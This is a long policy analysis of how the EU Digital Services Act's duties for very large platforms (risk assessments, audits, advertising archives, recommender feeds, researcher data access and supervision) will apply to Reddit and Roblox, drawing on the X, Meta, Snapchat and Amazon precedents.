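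The harm would be extremely severe, but Roblox would need its own records to estimate how probable it is. Suppose one million children under 13 in the EU play in a given month, and 2% of them, or 20,000, accept a request from an adult they do not know. Most of these contacts may be harmless, but if one adult in a thousand intended abuse, 20 children a month would be in danger. Roblox could not get the 2% figure from a study of the games industry, because that figure depends on the platform's own settings.

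A suitable measure would be to block connection requests from adults to children under 16 unless a parent consents, and to hide the children's profiles from strangers. This would inconvenience a 15-year-old who wants to play with an 18-year-old cousin, but a parent could quickly approve the cousin.

Roblox should decide in advance what would count as success. It could have testers pose as adult strangers and try to reach children's accounts, with a target of fewer than one in a thousand attempts succeeding. The testers would have to try connection requests, forums and the chat functions that creators build, because a determined adult would. The company could also introduce the rule in some countries a month before others and compare how many children in each group had contact with unknown adults.

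The number of reports to NCMEC would be a poor test, because it can rise when detection improves. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that much of the live voice and text is not kept for long, so logs of conversations may not be available. Roblox would therefore have to start counting contacts before it introduced the rule, though it could count them without storing what anyone said.

Roblox's assessment should also cover what happens after a child leaves the platform. Goanta says a marketplace must be aware and in control of the consequences of its operations even when they extend to other systems. She was talking about influencers, but the same reasoning applies when an adult finds a child on Roblox and commits a crime against that child elsewhere.

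### Illustration: threats in a volunteer-run subreddit

This illustration also uses invented numbers and is not Reddit's own assessment. A Czech-language subreddit has 150,000 members and four volunteer moderators. After a stabbing, some users post threats against a local minority, and others post angry but lawful comments about the police and immigration, at two in the morning when the moderators are asleep.

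The threats are illegal content, while the angry comments are legal but could still matter for civic discourse. Reddit would have to find out whether upvotes push the threats to the top of the page, whether its filters work as well in Czech as in English, and whether groups of accounts are arriving from outside to provoke conflict.

To estimate the probability, Reddit could ask Czech-speaking reviewers to read a random sample of 10,000 comments from similar communities. Suppose they found 20 illegal threats (0.2%), and half of these had stayed up for more than nine hours. Reddit would then know that threats were rare but that it was slow to remove them. More night staff would help it remove them faster, but a longer list of forbidden words probably wouldn't.

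Reddit could have Czech-speaking staff take over any report of a threat that volunteer moderators have not handled within an hour. The staff would apply the law and Reddit's site-wide rules, and leave the subreddit's own rules to its moderators. Reddit would not need to scan every comment, because the process starts with a user's report.

To test it, Reddit could introduce the night team in a random half of comparable subreddits and count how often people saw illegal threats before staff or moderators removed them. It would also need independent reviewers to check a sample of the removed comments. If views of threats fell by 60% while the share of removed comments that were lawful rose from 5% to 25%, Reddit would have reduced one systemic risk and increased another. Reddit could not detect this by counting removals alone, and the count might make the worse result look like a success.

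Reddit would also have to monitor whether volunteer moderators resigned. Those who feel that paid staff are overruling them at night may stop working during the day, which would leave the subreddit with less moderation than before.

### What the Commission expects for minors

Both illustrations concern harm that users do to each other. A service's design can also harm people. On 10 July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Meta's Instagram and Facebook in breach of the DSA because of their addictive design.

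The European Commission's investigation of Meta focuses on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender systems. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had not adequately assessed how these features affect users' physical and mental well-being, including that of minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission also considers Meta's existing measures ineffective.

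The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks from the screen, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) lists these changes but calls the legal basis contestable and argues that the decision is better understood as strategy and symbolism. No article of the DSA mentions infinite scroll, so the Commission has to derive its demands from the general duty to reduce risks. That duty covers design and well-being, so the Commission has a reasonable argument, but no court has yet ruled on it.

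The findings are not final and carry no penalty. Meta can now defend itself (PPC Land, 2026). The Commission took more than two years to reach this stage.

If the findings stand, they will matter to both newly designated companies. Reddit's feed also scrolls indefinitely. On Roblox, the people who build the games often design the features that keep children playing, and they can reward players for coming back every day. Roblox could not leave such rewards out of its risk assessment because others designed them, since Article 34 covers how people use a service as well as the service itself.

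An earlier finding against Meta is closer to Reddit's situation. In April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook do not effectively enforce their own minimum age of 13, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access*. Reddit has the same minimum age, and its failure to keep younger children out was central to the British fine. Roblox, by contrast, admits children from the age of five, so it has to make the service safe for them.

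### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

According to Palumbo's *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, few ideas have puzzled scholars of digital law as much as systemic risk. It had no precedent in media law or platform regulation, and scholars have interpreted it in radically different ways. A company can look up whether a threat is illegal, but there is no set threshold for how much harm to "civic discourse" is too much.

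Critics fear that companies will respond to this uncertainty by removing lawful posts. Companies do have an incentive to do so, because they may have to pay a large fine if they do too little about a risk, while a user who loses a lawful post can usually hope for little more than getting it back. *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, a July 2025 report by the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee, argued that the DSA leads companies to censor lawful speech even outside Europe.

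The DSA has several safeguards against this. Harm to freedom of expression is a systemic risk under Article 34, so an assessment that ignored wrongful removals would be incomplete. Measures to reduce risks must be proportionate and respect fundamental rights. The legal scholar Martin Husovec argued in *The Digital Services Act's Red Line* (2024) that the Commission may demand changes to a platform's design and procedures, but may not use the rules on risk to ban particular lawful statements.

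The DSA also forbids any general duty to monitor what users post. This safeguard is limited, because a company may still choose to scan everything if that is the cheapest way to show it has acted.

The EU's General Court narrowed the concept a little in its 2025 judgment against Amazon. Palumbo writes that the court treated systemic risks as large-scale risks to society and rejected comparisons with systemic risk in finance. On that reading, one offensive comment on Reddit is not a systemic risk, but a recommender system that shows such comments to millions of people might be.

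The Commission's record so far gives the critics only limited support. By 6 November 2026 it had fined three companies under the DSA. Two, Temu and AliExpress, are marketplaces, and it fined the third, X, for failures of transparency. The changes it wants from Meta concern features, not opinions. But this record would not show informal pressure or posts that a company removed out of caution. The danger is greater for Reddit than for Roblox, since people go to Reddit largely to argue, and its volunteer moderators already tend to remove political opponents' comments more readily than other comments.

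### Uninformative assessments

Other critics complain that companies can satisfy the duty with reports that reveal very little. In March 2025, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign groups, reviewed the first assessments, which large platforms had published in late 2024. It found that the assessments concentrated on what users post, neglected the platforms' own design, and gave too little data to judge whether the companies' measures worked.

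The Commission has reached a similar view of at least one assessment, Temu's. It quoted its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the assessment left regulators, users and the public "in the dark about the true scale of potential harm". She also said that risk assessments "are not box‐ticking exercises".

Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, since a full description of Roblox's grooming filters would help people get around them. But they could publish results without helping anyone evade a filter. Roblox could report the share of children who accept requests from unknown adults, and Reddit could report how long an illegal threat typically stays online in each language. The public may have to wait to find out whether they do, because the companies need not publish their assessments until three months after they receive the first audit report.

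## Audits, advertising archives, feeds and researcher access, with X as the precedent

### When the public will see the first assessments

Reddit and Roblox must send their first risk assessments to the European Commission and the ACM as soon as they are complete, long before the public sees them. X, formerly Twitter, had to deliver its first assessment by 28 August 2023 but missed the deadline. Eight days after it, the Commission sent X questions about risks to elections and public debate. X submitted the assessment on 14 September, according to the *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X €120 million.

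Publication follows a slower timetable. Article 42(4) of the DSA lets a company publish up to three months after it receives its audit report, and Article 37 requires an audit at least once a year. If the additional duties begin on 31 December 2026, the likely dates are as follows.

| Step | Likely latest date |
|---|---|
| First risk assessment goes to the Commission and the ACM | 31 December 2026 |
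| First transparency report with the extra details required of a VLOP | End of February 2027 |
| First audit report | End of December 2027 |
| Publication of the risk assessment, the measures taken and the audit report | End of March 2028 |

The platforms that the Commission designated in April 2023 roughly followed this schedule, publishing their first assessments in late 2024, about 15 months after their additional duties began. Reddit and Roblox may publish sooner. If they wait as long as the law allows, their first assessments will be 15 months old when the public sees them, and each company should already have finished its second. The companies may remove confidential information and details that would weaken their security, but the Commission receives the full version.

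The transparency reports will come out much earlier. Article 42 requires them twice a year, and in them the company must state how many people it assigns to content moderation in each official EU language and what training they have. Reddit's reports would show for the first time how many of its paid staff can read Czech or Greek. The count probably won't include volunteer moderators, because Reddit does not employ them.

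### An audit that the company pays for

The audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants the same contract next year has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the DSA prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

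The audit covers the general duties as well as the additional ones. An auditor will therefore have to check every year how Roblox meets the Article 28 duty to protect minors, and how Reddit deals with reports of illegal content. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the company has a month to explain how it will follow them or why it won't.

X's 2024 audit shows the risk of relying on an audit's overall opinion. The auditors concluded that X complied with the duty to keep a public advertising archive. Yet they had been unable to use the archive's application programming interface (API), which lets software request data directly, and they described the search results as "overly challenging for the average user". The European Commission replied that a favourable audit does not prevent it from finding a breach, and it cited the auditors' observations against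 X. The test results may also be the most useful parts of Reddit's and Roblox's audits.

X's 2025 audit contained no conclusions about the duties that the Commission was investigating, which shows that an audit can leave out the duties most in doubt.

Article 41 requires Reddit and Roblox to each set up a compliance function, a department that monitors whether the company follows the DSA and is independent of the teams that run the service. Its head reports directly to the company's top management and cannot be removed without its approval. If a team at Roblox wanted to launch a new chat feature, the head of compliance could tell top management that the feature needed a risk assessment first.

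### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 requires a VLOP to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat considers this relatively straightforward for Roblox, which ranks user-made games on a page called "Recommended for You". Roblox could offer a list sorted by popularity or date and still hide games with the wrong maturity rating from a nine-year-old, since applying an age limit does not require predicting what the child will enjoy.

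Such a list would not necessarily be safer, because it could show every child the same popular games, including any that press players to spend Robux. Article 38 also requires platforms only to offer the option, not to make it the default, so a child who never opens the settings may see no difference.

Reddit's home feed mixes posts from subreddits the user has joined with suggestions from other subreddits. Users choose which subreddits to join, so Reddit can sort those posts by date or votes without profiling anyone. The suggestions involve profiling if Reddit selects them according to what the user has read before. A version without profiling could leave them out or suggest the same popular posts to everyone.

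A company can also offer the choice in a way that few people find or use. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the feeds on Instagram and Facebook, and that Meta had to introduce a new interface in the Netherlands. Meta appealed but withdrew its objections to changing the interface. Reddit's EU company is Dutch and Roblox's legal representative is based in the Netherlands, so a Dutch group that objected to either company's design could bring a case in its own country.

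### Advertisements on Roblox and Reddit

Article 39 requires a public, searchable archive of all the advertisements on a service, each kept until a year after it last appeared. For each advertisement, the archive must give the content, the advertiser, whoever paid for it, if different, the dates, the number of people reached and the main criteria for choosing or excluding an audience. It may not contain personal data about the people who saw the advertisement.

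Roblox shows video advertisements and billboards inside its games. It sells them through Google and two other advertising technology companies, Magnite and PubMatic, and limits them to users aged 13 and over, according to PPC Land. Children under 13 see only contextual advertising, which depends on the surrounding content and not on data about the child. In June 2026 Roblox made SuperAwesome its only outside partner for such advertising worldwide.

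These age limits allow a 14-year-old to see a Roblox billboard, but the DSA's ban on profiling minors for advertising still applies. Roblox checks ages before it lets people chat, so it would struggle to argue that it did not know a user was a minor.

The archive should let parents and researchers see which companies advertise to children on Roblox. If a snack manufacturer bought billboards in games popular with 13-year-olds, the archive would have to show each billboard, who bought it and how many people it reached in the EU.

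Companies may disagree about how much they must disclose when advertisements are targeted by context instead of audience. The archive must give the targeting criteria for advertisements aimed at "particular groups of recipients". Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that this does not cover the topics an advertiser wants to appear beside in ChatGPT, because topics describe conversations and not people. Roblox could make the same argument about a contextual advertisement in a game for young children, and Reddit about one in a subreddit on diabetes. The argument is weak in both cases because the advertiser picks the place to reach the people who go there. The Commission could settle the question by issuing guidelines under Article 39.

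Reddit's advertising archive will mainly contain promoted posts, which look much like other posts but carry a label. It must also include posts that users declare as advertising, but it can't reveal people who are secretly paid to praise products in the comments.

The archive will also reveal little about the misleading sales that the ACM is investigating on Roblox. The DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform displays in return for payment. If a creator pays Roblox to display a game prominently, that is an advertisement. A pop-up inside the game that urges a child to buy a sword probably is not, because nobody has paid Roblox to display it.

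### What was wrong with X's archive

X had an advertising archive and argued that users could search it by several criteria. The European Commission tested the archive and found it of little use to anyone who did not already know what they were looking for.

A user had to choose one advertiser, one country and a period for every search, and could not search by product, topic or target group. A researcher looking for unknown scam advertisements would first have had to guess the name of the scammer's account.

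Each search then took at least three minutes and 20 seconds, even if there was nothing to find. The Commission's technical staff found that the user's browser sent X a request every two seconds to check whether the report was ready, and that X released it only after exactly 100 requests. When the staff sent the requests faster, they got the same reports in about 15 seconds. X denied slowing the tool deliberately and blamed its technical architecture. The Commission answered that a company has to build an architecture that lets it comply.

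At X's speed, checking one advertiser in all 27 EU countries would take 90 minutes, and checking 100 advertisers would take 150 hours.

Many advertisements were also missing from X's archive. A French researcher took a random sample of 250 advertisements that 151 X users in France had seen, and found only 58% of them in the archive. In a second sample, of advertisements from large advertisers, 52% were there. X objected that the study was small and covered only France. But the researcher had chosen one country because X's tool could search only one at a time, and the Commission's own test also found advertisements missing. A report on one large advertiser in Germany listed more than 260 advertisements in May 2024 and none in June, although some were less than a year old.

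The other faults included these:

- Results came only as a file to download, which users needed other software to open.
- The file gave a link to each advertisement instead of its content, so the content was lost if the advertiser deleted or changed the post.
- X did not always name the person who had paid.
- The list of posts that users had declared as advertising repeated every entry at least 57 times, and at 13 gigabytes was too large for ordinary software.
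- The API returned an error message, even to people who paid $100 a month for access.

Reddit could easily repeat X's problem of missing content in its advertising archive. Promoted posts are still posts, so an archive that only linked to them would have the same weakness as X's. Reddit will have to keep a copy of each promoted post in the archive itself.

Publishing advertisers' names could also cause difficulty. X said that naming individuals who paid for advertisements would violate their privacy. The Commission replied that the DSA requires the name, and that people who advertise on X do so as traders and must expect this. That is reasonable for a shop, but more awkward for a Reddit user who might pay to promote a post about an illness under a made-up name. If teenage creators can pay to promote games on Roblox, the company might have to publish minors' names.

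X complained that the Commission had never issued guidelines on what an archive should look like, and that other platforms had read the law the same way. The complaint about guidelines has some merit, because the DSA does not define "multicriteria queries", the kind of search an archive must allow. But no reading of the law would excuse an API that does not work or an archive that lacks nearly half the advertisements. Reddit and Roblox can now also consult a decision of more than 180 pages on the subject.

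TikTok settled a similar case by promising to show each advertisement in full, as it appears in users' feeds, and to update its archive more quickly, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted these commitments on 5 December 2025, the day it fined X.

### Internal data for regulators and vetted researchers

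Article 40 lets the Commission and the ACM demand the data they need to check whether a company complies with the DSA. The Commission could, for example, ask Roblox how many children in the EU accepted connection requests from adults they did not know. Both regulators can also ask the company to explain how its algorithms work.

Vetted researchers can get internal data too. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that the data will be secure. The company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security problem.

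Such access could answer several open questions about both companies. Researchers could ask Roblox how often its facial age checks mistake adults for teenagers, or how many conversations Sentinel wrongly flags. They could ask Reddit for data on accounts it suspects are automated, which would help show how common covert AI-written comments are.

The procedure is new and has started slowly. Germany's Digital Services Coordinator had received only eight applications by the end of 2025, and researchers withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land. These figures are weak evidence about the Dutch ACM, but they suggest that a study of Roblox or Reddit will not begin as soon as the duties apply.

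Researchers also cannot obtain data that Roblox has not kept, such as much of its live chat and, as Olaizola Rosenblat adds, records of how people play. Keeping all of it would create a large new store of children's conversations, which would itself be a risk. Keeping samples, or counts of events such as blocked messages, might be more sensible. The Commission has not yet explained what it expects of a game.

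### How X failed researchers

Article 40(12) gives researchers a separate right to data that anyone can see on the service. They do not need a regulator's approval or a university post, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, request only what they need and use it only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

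Twitter used to give researchers unusually generous access to such data. Its free academic programme let them download 10 million posts a month. Twitter closed the programme in spring 2023, a few months before the DSA began to apply to the company. By November, researchers had halted or cancelled more than 100 projects, according to the European Commission.

Until November 2023, the only working access X offered researchers was its commercial service. The cheaper paid version provided 10,000 posts a month, too few for most studies, and the next version up cost $5,000 a month. X said that researchers could also have requested free access through a general email address, but it had not told them this, and none of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew about it.

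X then introduced an application form. X received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none before 26 January 2024. By 8 May 2024 it had given 12 researchers access. According to Fabbri, X rejected 95.8% of applications.

The Commission objected to the reasons for these rejections as well as their number. X turned down some researchers because they worked outside the EU, though the DSA does not require them to work there, and told its staff to reject people who did not belong to a suitable organisation. It also rejected projects because they were not "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission held that the word limits what researchers may use the data for, and that a project can contribute to understanding these risks even if it also covers other subjects. Three employees assessed the applications alongside their other work.

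Successful applicants got free access for six months, whatever the length of their project, and could download one million posts a month. X's users publish several hundred million posts a day, so a month's allowance was less than 1% of one day's posts.

X warned that a company or a hostile government could pose as a researcher to gather information about users, and that even public posts can reveal sensitive things when someone analyses millions of them. These are good reasons to check applicants, but they do not explain why X asked for details of an organisation's board members, or why it kept some applicants waiting for months before rejecting them because of an address it had known from the start.

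### Reddit's ban on scraping

X's terms also forbade scraping, the use of software to collect data from web pages, without the company's written consent. The European Commission treated this as part of the breach. In its view, Article 40(12) requires a platform to give eligible researchers data and not to forbid them from collecting public data themselves. Some studies depend on scraping. To find out how a recommender system reacts to different users, researchers have to record what it displays, which X's API could not show them.

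X offered to consider individual requests for permission. The Commission rejected this too, because researchers who already have the right to collect the data would lose time asking. It added that the ban hinders research even if X never enforces it, since university ethics boards are reluctant to approve projects that break a platform's terms.

This part of the decision matters most for Reddit. Reddit's user agreement has long prohibited scraping without the company's prior written consent, in terms close to X's. The company has charged heavy users of its API since 2023 and has run a programme through which academics can apply for data. If Reddit's terms make no exception for eligible researchers when the additional duties begin, they will fail the test the Commission applied to X.

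Reddit has more to lose from scraping than most platforms because it sells access to its users' conversations to AI companies, including Google and OpenAI. Those sales would be worth less if anyone could copy the conversations for free. X similarly argued that it would lose paying customers if it allowed scraping. The Commission answered that the exception need only cover eligible researchers. A platform may still forbid everyone else to scrape and use technical checks to stop them.

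Reddit could therefore comply by adding a clause to its terms and a way to recognise eligible researchers. Recognising them is harder, because Reddit's systems cannot easily tell a sociologist's software from an AI company's. Reddit could let researchers register their software, but if it spent weeks reviewing each registration, it would in effect be requiring permission again.

The Commission's reading is open to dispute because Article 40(12) does not mention scraping, and the Commission relies partly on the DSA's preamble, under which platforms "should not prevent" eligible researchers from using public data. A court could decide that a free, fast and complete API is enough, but Reddit would take a considerable risk by counting on that.

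Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but does not let them post comments under false identities, so it would not have covered the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview. Researchers who collect Reddit posts must also follow data protection law, which matters because people may later delete what they wrote.

On Roblox, public data would include each game's description page, rating and player count. A researcher could use it to check whether games with violent titles carry a "mild" rating. Children's profiles are a difficult case. eSafety found that anyone on Roblox could see them, but researchers should not collect lists of children's friends in bulk merely because Roblox fails to hide them.

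### X's fine and its action plan

The fine consisted of €35 million for the archive, €40 million for researcher access and €45 million for blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts X had verified. The Commission made Elon Musk personally liable for the fine together with his companies. It reduced the amount because the DSA was new and the Commission had not found a company in breach of it before, so Reddit and Roblox are unlikely to get the same reduction.

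On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its advertising archive and researcher access. X promised faster searches, more information about each advertisement and a working API, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* reports that X will also add filters for advertisements' content and targeting, and display the results on the archive's own page. Eligible researchers will get free data and quicker decisions, and X's terms will no longer forbid them from scraping public data.

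In its opinion of 15 June, the European Board for Digital Services considered the proposed changes partially adequate, but found the arrangements for auditing them, and therefore the plan as a whole, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit. Its improved advertising archive is therefore due within weeks of the first archives from Reddit and Roblox. Researchers will have waited almost three and a half years for it, since X's duties began in August 2023.

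### Amazon's challenge to the duties

Amazon challenged these duties by asking the EU's General Court to annul the designation of its marketplace. It argued that the law behind the designation violated several fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and the protection of confidential information. In September 2023 a judge suspended Amazon's duty to publish an advertising archive, but the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. The General Court dismissed the whole case on 19 November 2025.

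Amazon argued that the duties were expensive and would require complex changes to its computer systems. It said a feed without profiling would make it harder to show customers what they wanted, and that the advertising archive and researcher access would put it at a disadvantage against smaller marketplaces that had to reveal less.

The General Court agreed that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business and can be costly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), a press release on the judgment. But lawmakers may limit that freedom to prevent risks to society. The Court found no obvious error in their view that platforms with more than 45 million users can pose such risks, since they can expose so many people to illegal content.

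The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Amazon v Commission* (2025) reports the Court's view that offering a feed without profiling does not harm customers, because those who dislike it can switch back. The Court also found that Amazon had no evidence that the archive or researcher access would drive anyone away, and that much of the information in the archive was already public.

The Court accepted that the archive and researcher access interfere with Amazon's confidentiality rights, but considered the interference proportionate. The law strictly limits what the archive reveals, and researchers must meet security and confidentiality conditions before they receive internal data.

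The Court asked only whether the duties were "manifestly inappropriate", a test that gives lawmakers wide discretion. The judgment therefore does not establish that the archive or the audits are worth their cost, but it makes a similar challenge by Reddit or Roblox unlikely to succeed. Their case would be weaker than Amazon's, because Amazon could argue that a shop differs from a social network, while Reddit and Roblox consist largely of what their users publish.

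Amazon had until about the end of January 2026 to appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law, but it is unclear whether it did. An appeal would not by itself suspend the duties for Amazon or anyone else.

Cases by the companies behind Pornhub, XVideos and Stripchat, which were still pending when the General Court ruled against Amazon, may matter more for the archive. A&L Goodbody expect them to raise the question of whether naming advertisers could expose individuals to harassment, which Amazon's case did not. If the Court finds that some advertisers need protection, Reddit might be able to withhold the names of people who promote posts on sensitive subjects.

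## Who supervises the two companies, with Snapchat as the precedent

The Commission and the Dutch regulator, the ACM, share supervision of Reddit and Roblox. Article 56 of the DSA determines which of them may act in a given case. The investigation of Snapchat, which the ACM opened and the Commission took over six months later, is the best guide to how this works for a service with many young users.

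### How Article 56 divides the work

Under Article 56, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, only the Commission can enforce the additional duties of very large platforms, such as the risk assessment, the audit and the advertising archive, so the ACM cannot fine Roblox for a poor risk assessment.

The Commission and the ACM share enforcement of the general duties, including the Article 28 duty to protect minors. The ACM can enforce these duties against Reddit and Roblox, but if the Commission opens proceedings for an infringement, the ACM loses its power over that infringement and has to hand over what it knows. A Commission request for information does not have this effect.

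The national powers to supervise a company belong to the EU country where it has its main establishment. The European Commission's supervision page lists Reddit Netherlands B.V. as Reddit's EU company. It lists no EU company for Roblox, which has appointed a legal representative in the Netherlands to deal with the authorities on its behalf. Under Article 56, this appointment gives the Dutch authorities the same powers as an establishment would.

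Where users live does not affect which authority supervises the platform. If an adult contacts a child in Poland on Roblox, the ACM or the Commission, not the Polish coordinator, is responsible for supervising the platform's safeguards. If Roblox had not appointed a representative, all 27 member states could have acted against it.

Companies can influence which national authority supervises them, as Reddit did when it left Irish jurisdiction. Very large platforms gain less from moving, because the Commission supervises them wherever they are based. The ACM is now the coordinator for six of the 28 designated services, and its Irish counterpart for 17.

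### The Dutch authorities

The ACM has had full power to enforce the DSA only since 4 February 2025, according to its *Digital Services Act Annual activity report 2025*, and opened its first formal DSA investigations that year. The Dutch Data Protection Authority enforces the DSA's rules on explaining recommender systems and its bans on certain advertising based on profiling. If Roblox used profiling to choose which billboard ad to show a 14-year-old, that authority, not the ACM, would be responsible on the Dutch side.

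The ACM received 727 complaints about possible breaches of the DSA in 2025, up from 256 in 2024. It sent 316 of them to coordinators in other countries and used the remaining 411 in its investigations and in setting priorities. It gave no separate figures for Reddit or Roblox. Employees of either company can contact the Commission anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

### From vapes to a wider investigation of Snapchat

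Snapchat is a messaging and social media app with 102 million users in the EU. In late August 2025 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation asked the ACM to act against the app, arguing that it did too little to stop people from selling vapes to minors. *Snapchat hit with Dutch probe over online sale of vapes to minors* (Kroet, 2025) describes the complainants as doctors. The ACM opened an investigation on 9 September.

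Selling vapes online is illegal in the Netherlands, but an agency other than the ACM enforces the tobacco law. The ACM said its own task was to assess whether Snapchat's measures for minors were effective. Likewise, when a crime is committed on Roblox, the police pursue the offender and the ACM examines Roblox's safeguards.

Snapchat had been a VLOP since April 2023, so the Commission could have opened its own case at any time. It stayed in contact with the ACM and, on 10 October 2025, asked Snapchat about its age checks and the sale of drugs and vapes. On 26 March 2026 it opened formal proceedings.

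According to the ACM, the Commission had by then determined that the risks to Snapchat's users were systemic and so fell under the stricter duties for very large online platforms. The ACM could have ruled on Article 28, but it had no power to enforce the duty to reduce systemic risks.

The case also became much wider, covering five areas according to the Commission's press release, which is reproduced in EU Reporter's *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules*. The last column of the table adds the nearest parallels on Reddit or Roblox, but these are not part of the Commission's case.

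| Area | What the Commission suspects on Snapchat | Nearest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Snapchat relies on users to state their own age, which neither keeps out children under 13 nor shows who is under 17 | Reddit has the same minimum age and works out many users' ages from indirect clues |
| Contact with adults | Adults pose as minors and approach children for sexual exploitation or to recruit them for crimes | eSafety's testers reached children on Roblox through connection requests and forums |
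| Default settings | Snapchat suggests children's accounts to other users and leaves notifications on | eSafety found that anyone on Roblox could see a child's profile |
| Illegal and age-restricted products | Moderation fails to stop posts that tell people where to buy drugs, vapes or alcohol | Reddit users could post similar tips, though no EU authority appears to have raised this |
| Reporting of illegal content | The reporting tools are hard to reach and may use dark patterns | Reddit and Roblox already have the same duty to make reporting easy |

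Roblox is in a better position than Snapchat on age assurance because it does not rely only on users' stated ages before they chat. Its weak point is closer to the issue in the third row. The Commission assessed Snapchat against its own guidelines, under which adults should not be able to find minors easily on a platform.

Snapchat may still disprove the suspicions. The company said it had "fully cooperated" with the Commission, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU regulators investigate Snapchat ‘for failing to protect children’* (2026). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said when announcing the investigation that Snapchat "appears to have overlooked" the DSA's high safety standards (Euronews, 2026).

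Much of the Commission's evidence came from Snapchat's own risk assessments for 2023, 2024 and 2025 and its answers to the October questions. The Commission also used information from the ACM, the Bundesnetzagentur (Germany's coordinator), academic researchers and campaign groups. Germany's state media authorities supplied many leads, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026). Reddit and Roblox should therefore expect the Commission to read their first assessments as possible evidence against them.

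The European Commission's short notice *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules* (2026) describes the case as a joint investigation with the Dutch coordinator, the ACM. The full press release states that the Commission "takes charge" of it. The second description is more exact, because the ACM is part of the investigation team but the Commission leads it and will decide the case.

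Widening a case can delay a decision on the issue that prompted it. On 6 November 2026, more than 14 months after the foundation's complaint about vapes, the supervision page still listed no preliminary findings against Snapchat.

### What could happen to the Dutch investigation of Roblox

The ACM began investigating Roblox's protection of minors on 30 January 2026. Roblox was not yet a VLOP, so the ACM handled the case alone. Now that Roblox has been designated, the Commission can take over the case. As of 6 December 2026, neither authority appears to have announced a result or a transfer. The ACM estimated that the investigation would take 12 months, until about the end of January 2027.

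The ACM could finish the case alone. It says that if it finds a breach, it can impose a binding instruction, a fine or an order with periodic payments. The DSA caps both national and Commission fines at 6% of worldwide turnover, so a Dutch decision would not necessarily be cheaper for Roblox.

The Commission could instead take over, as it did with Snapchat. It has already treated contact between adults and children as a systemic risk in that case, and the Dutch case covers minors throughout the EU. The ACM could also ask the Commission to step in. The rules, reproduced by Prighter, let a coordinator refer a VLOP to the Commission if it suspects systemic breaches that seriously affect users in its country.

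The timing makes taking over the Roblox case less attractive to the Commission than taking over the Snapchat case was. When the Commission opened proceedings against Snapchat, it had three of the company's annual risk assessments, but Roblox has not yet had to submit its first. The Commission took over the Snapchat case after six and a half months, while the ACM has worked on the Roblox case for more than ten. The Commission could use the ACM's evidence, but it would still have to issue its own findings and give Roblox time to respond.

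The ACM and the Commission could also pursue different duties at the same time. The ACM might decide whether Roblox's settings met Article 28 in 2026, while the Commission examined the company's first risk assessment. This would be lawful because the ACM loses its power only over the infringement that the Commission takes up. But the two cases could easily overlap. If strangers can see a child's profile, Roblox may have both breached Article 28 and failed to reduce a systemic risk. Roblox could then object that two authorities were punishing it for the same conduct.

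The ACM, the Dutch regulator, seems slightly more likely to reach its own decision on Article 28 than to have the Commission take over the case, mainly because it should be close to finishing its investigation. The Commission would then turn to the risk assessment later. A takeover could become more likely if the investigation runs well past January, because the Commission will then have Roblox's assessment and a better basis for its own case.

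### From a request for information to a decision

On 6 November 2026 the supervision page listed no action against Reddit or Roblox beyond their designation, and no further action against them appears to have become public by 6 December. This is not unusual, as the page also lists no action against Wikipedia, three and a half years after its designation, and only one request for information to Pinterest.

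The Commission usually starts with a request for information. It can also interview people, carry out inspections and order a company to preserve documents, as it did with TikTok in December 2024 over the Romanian elections. It may use its investigative powers before it opens a case. Snapchat received five requests for information before the Commission opened proceedings, so a first request to Reddit would not mean that a fine was near.

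The Commission opens formal proceedings to investigate specific suspected breaches, most recently against Booking.com on 21 October 2026. If the evidence supports its suspicions, it issues preliminary findings. The company can then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services.

The latest preliminary findings came on 3 December 2026 and concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for failing to learn from experience, because the risk had stayed largely the same over the company's first four annual assessments. Roblox could face the same criticism if it reported the same grooming risk every year and changed little. The Commission also used complaints it had received from the Irish,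 Czech and Austrian coordinators, so a complaint to a national authority can be used in a Commission case.

A company can offer commitments to settle a case, and these become binding if the Commission accepts them. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promise to let users reach the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to make the changes. The Commission had opened the proceedings 31 months earlier, so settling a case this way is not necessarily quick.

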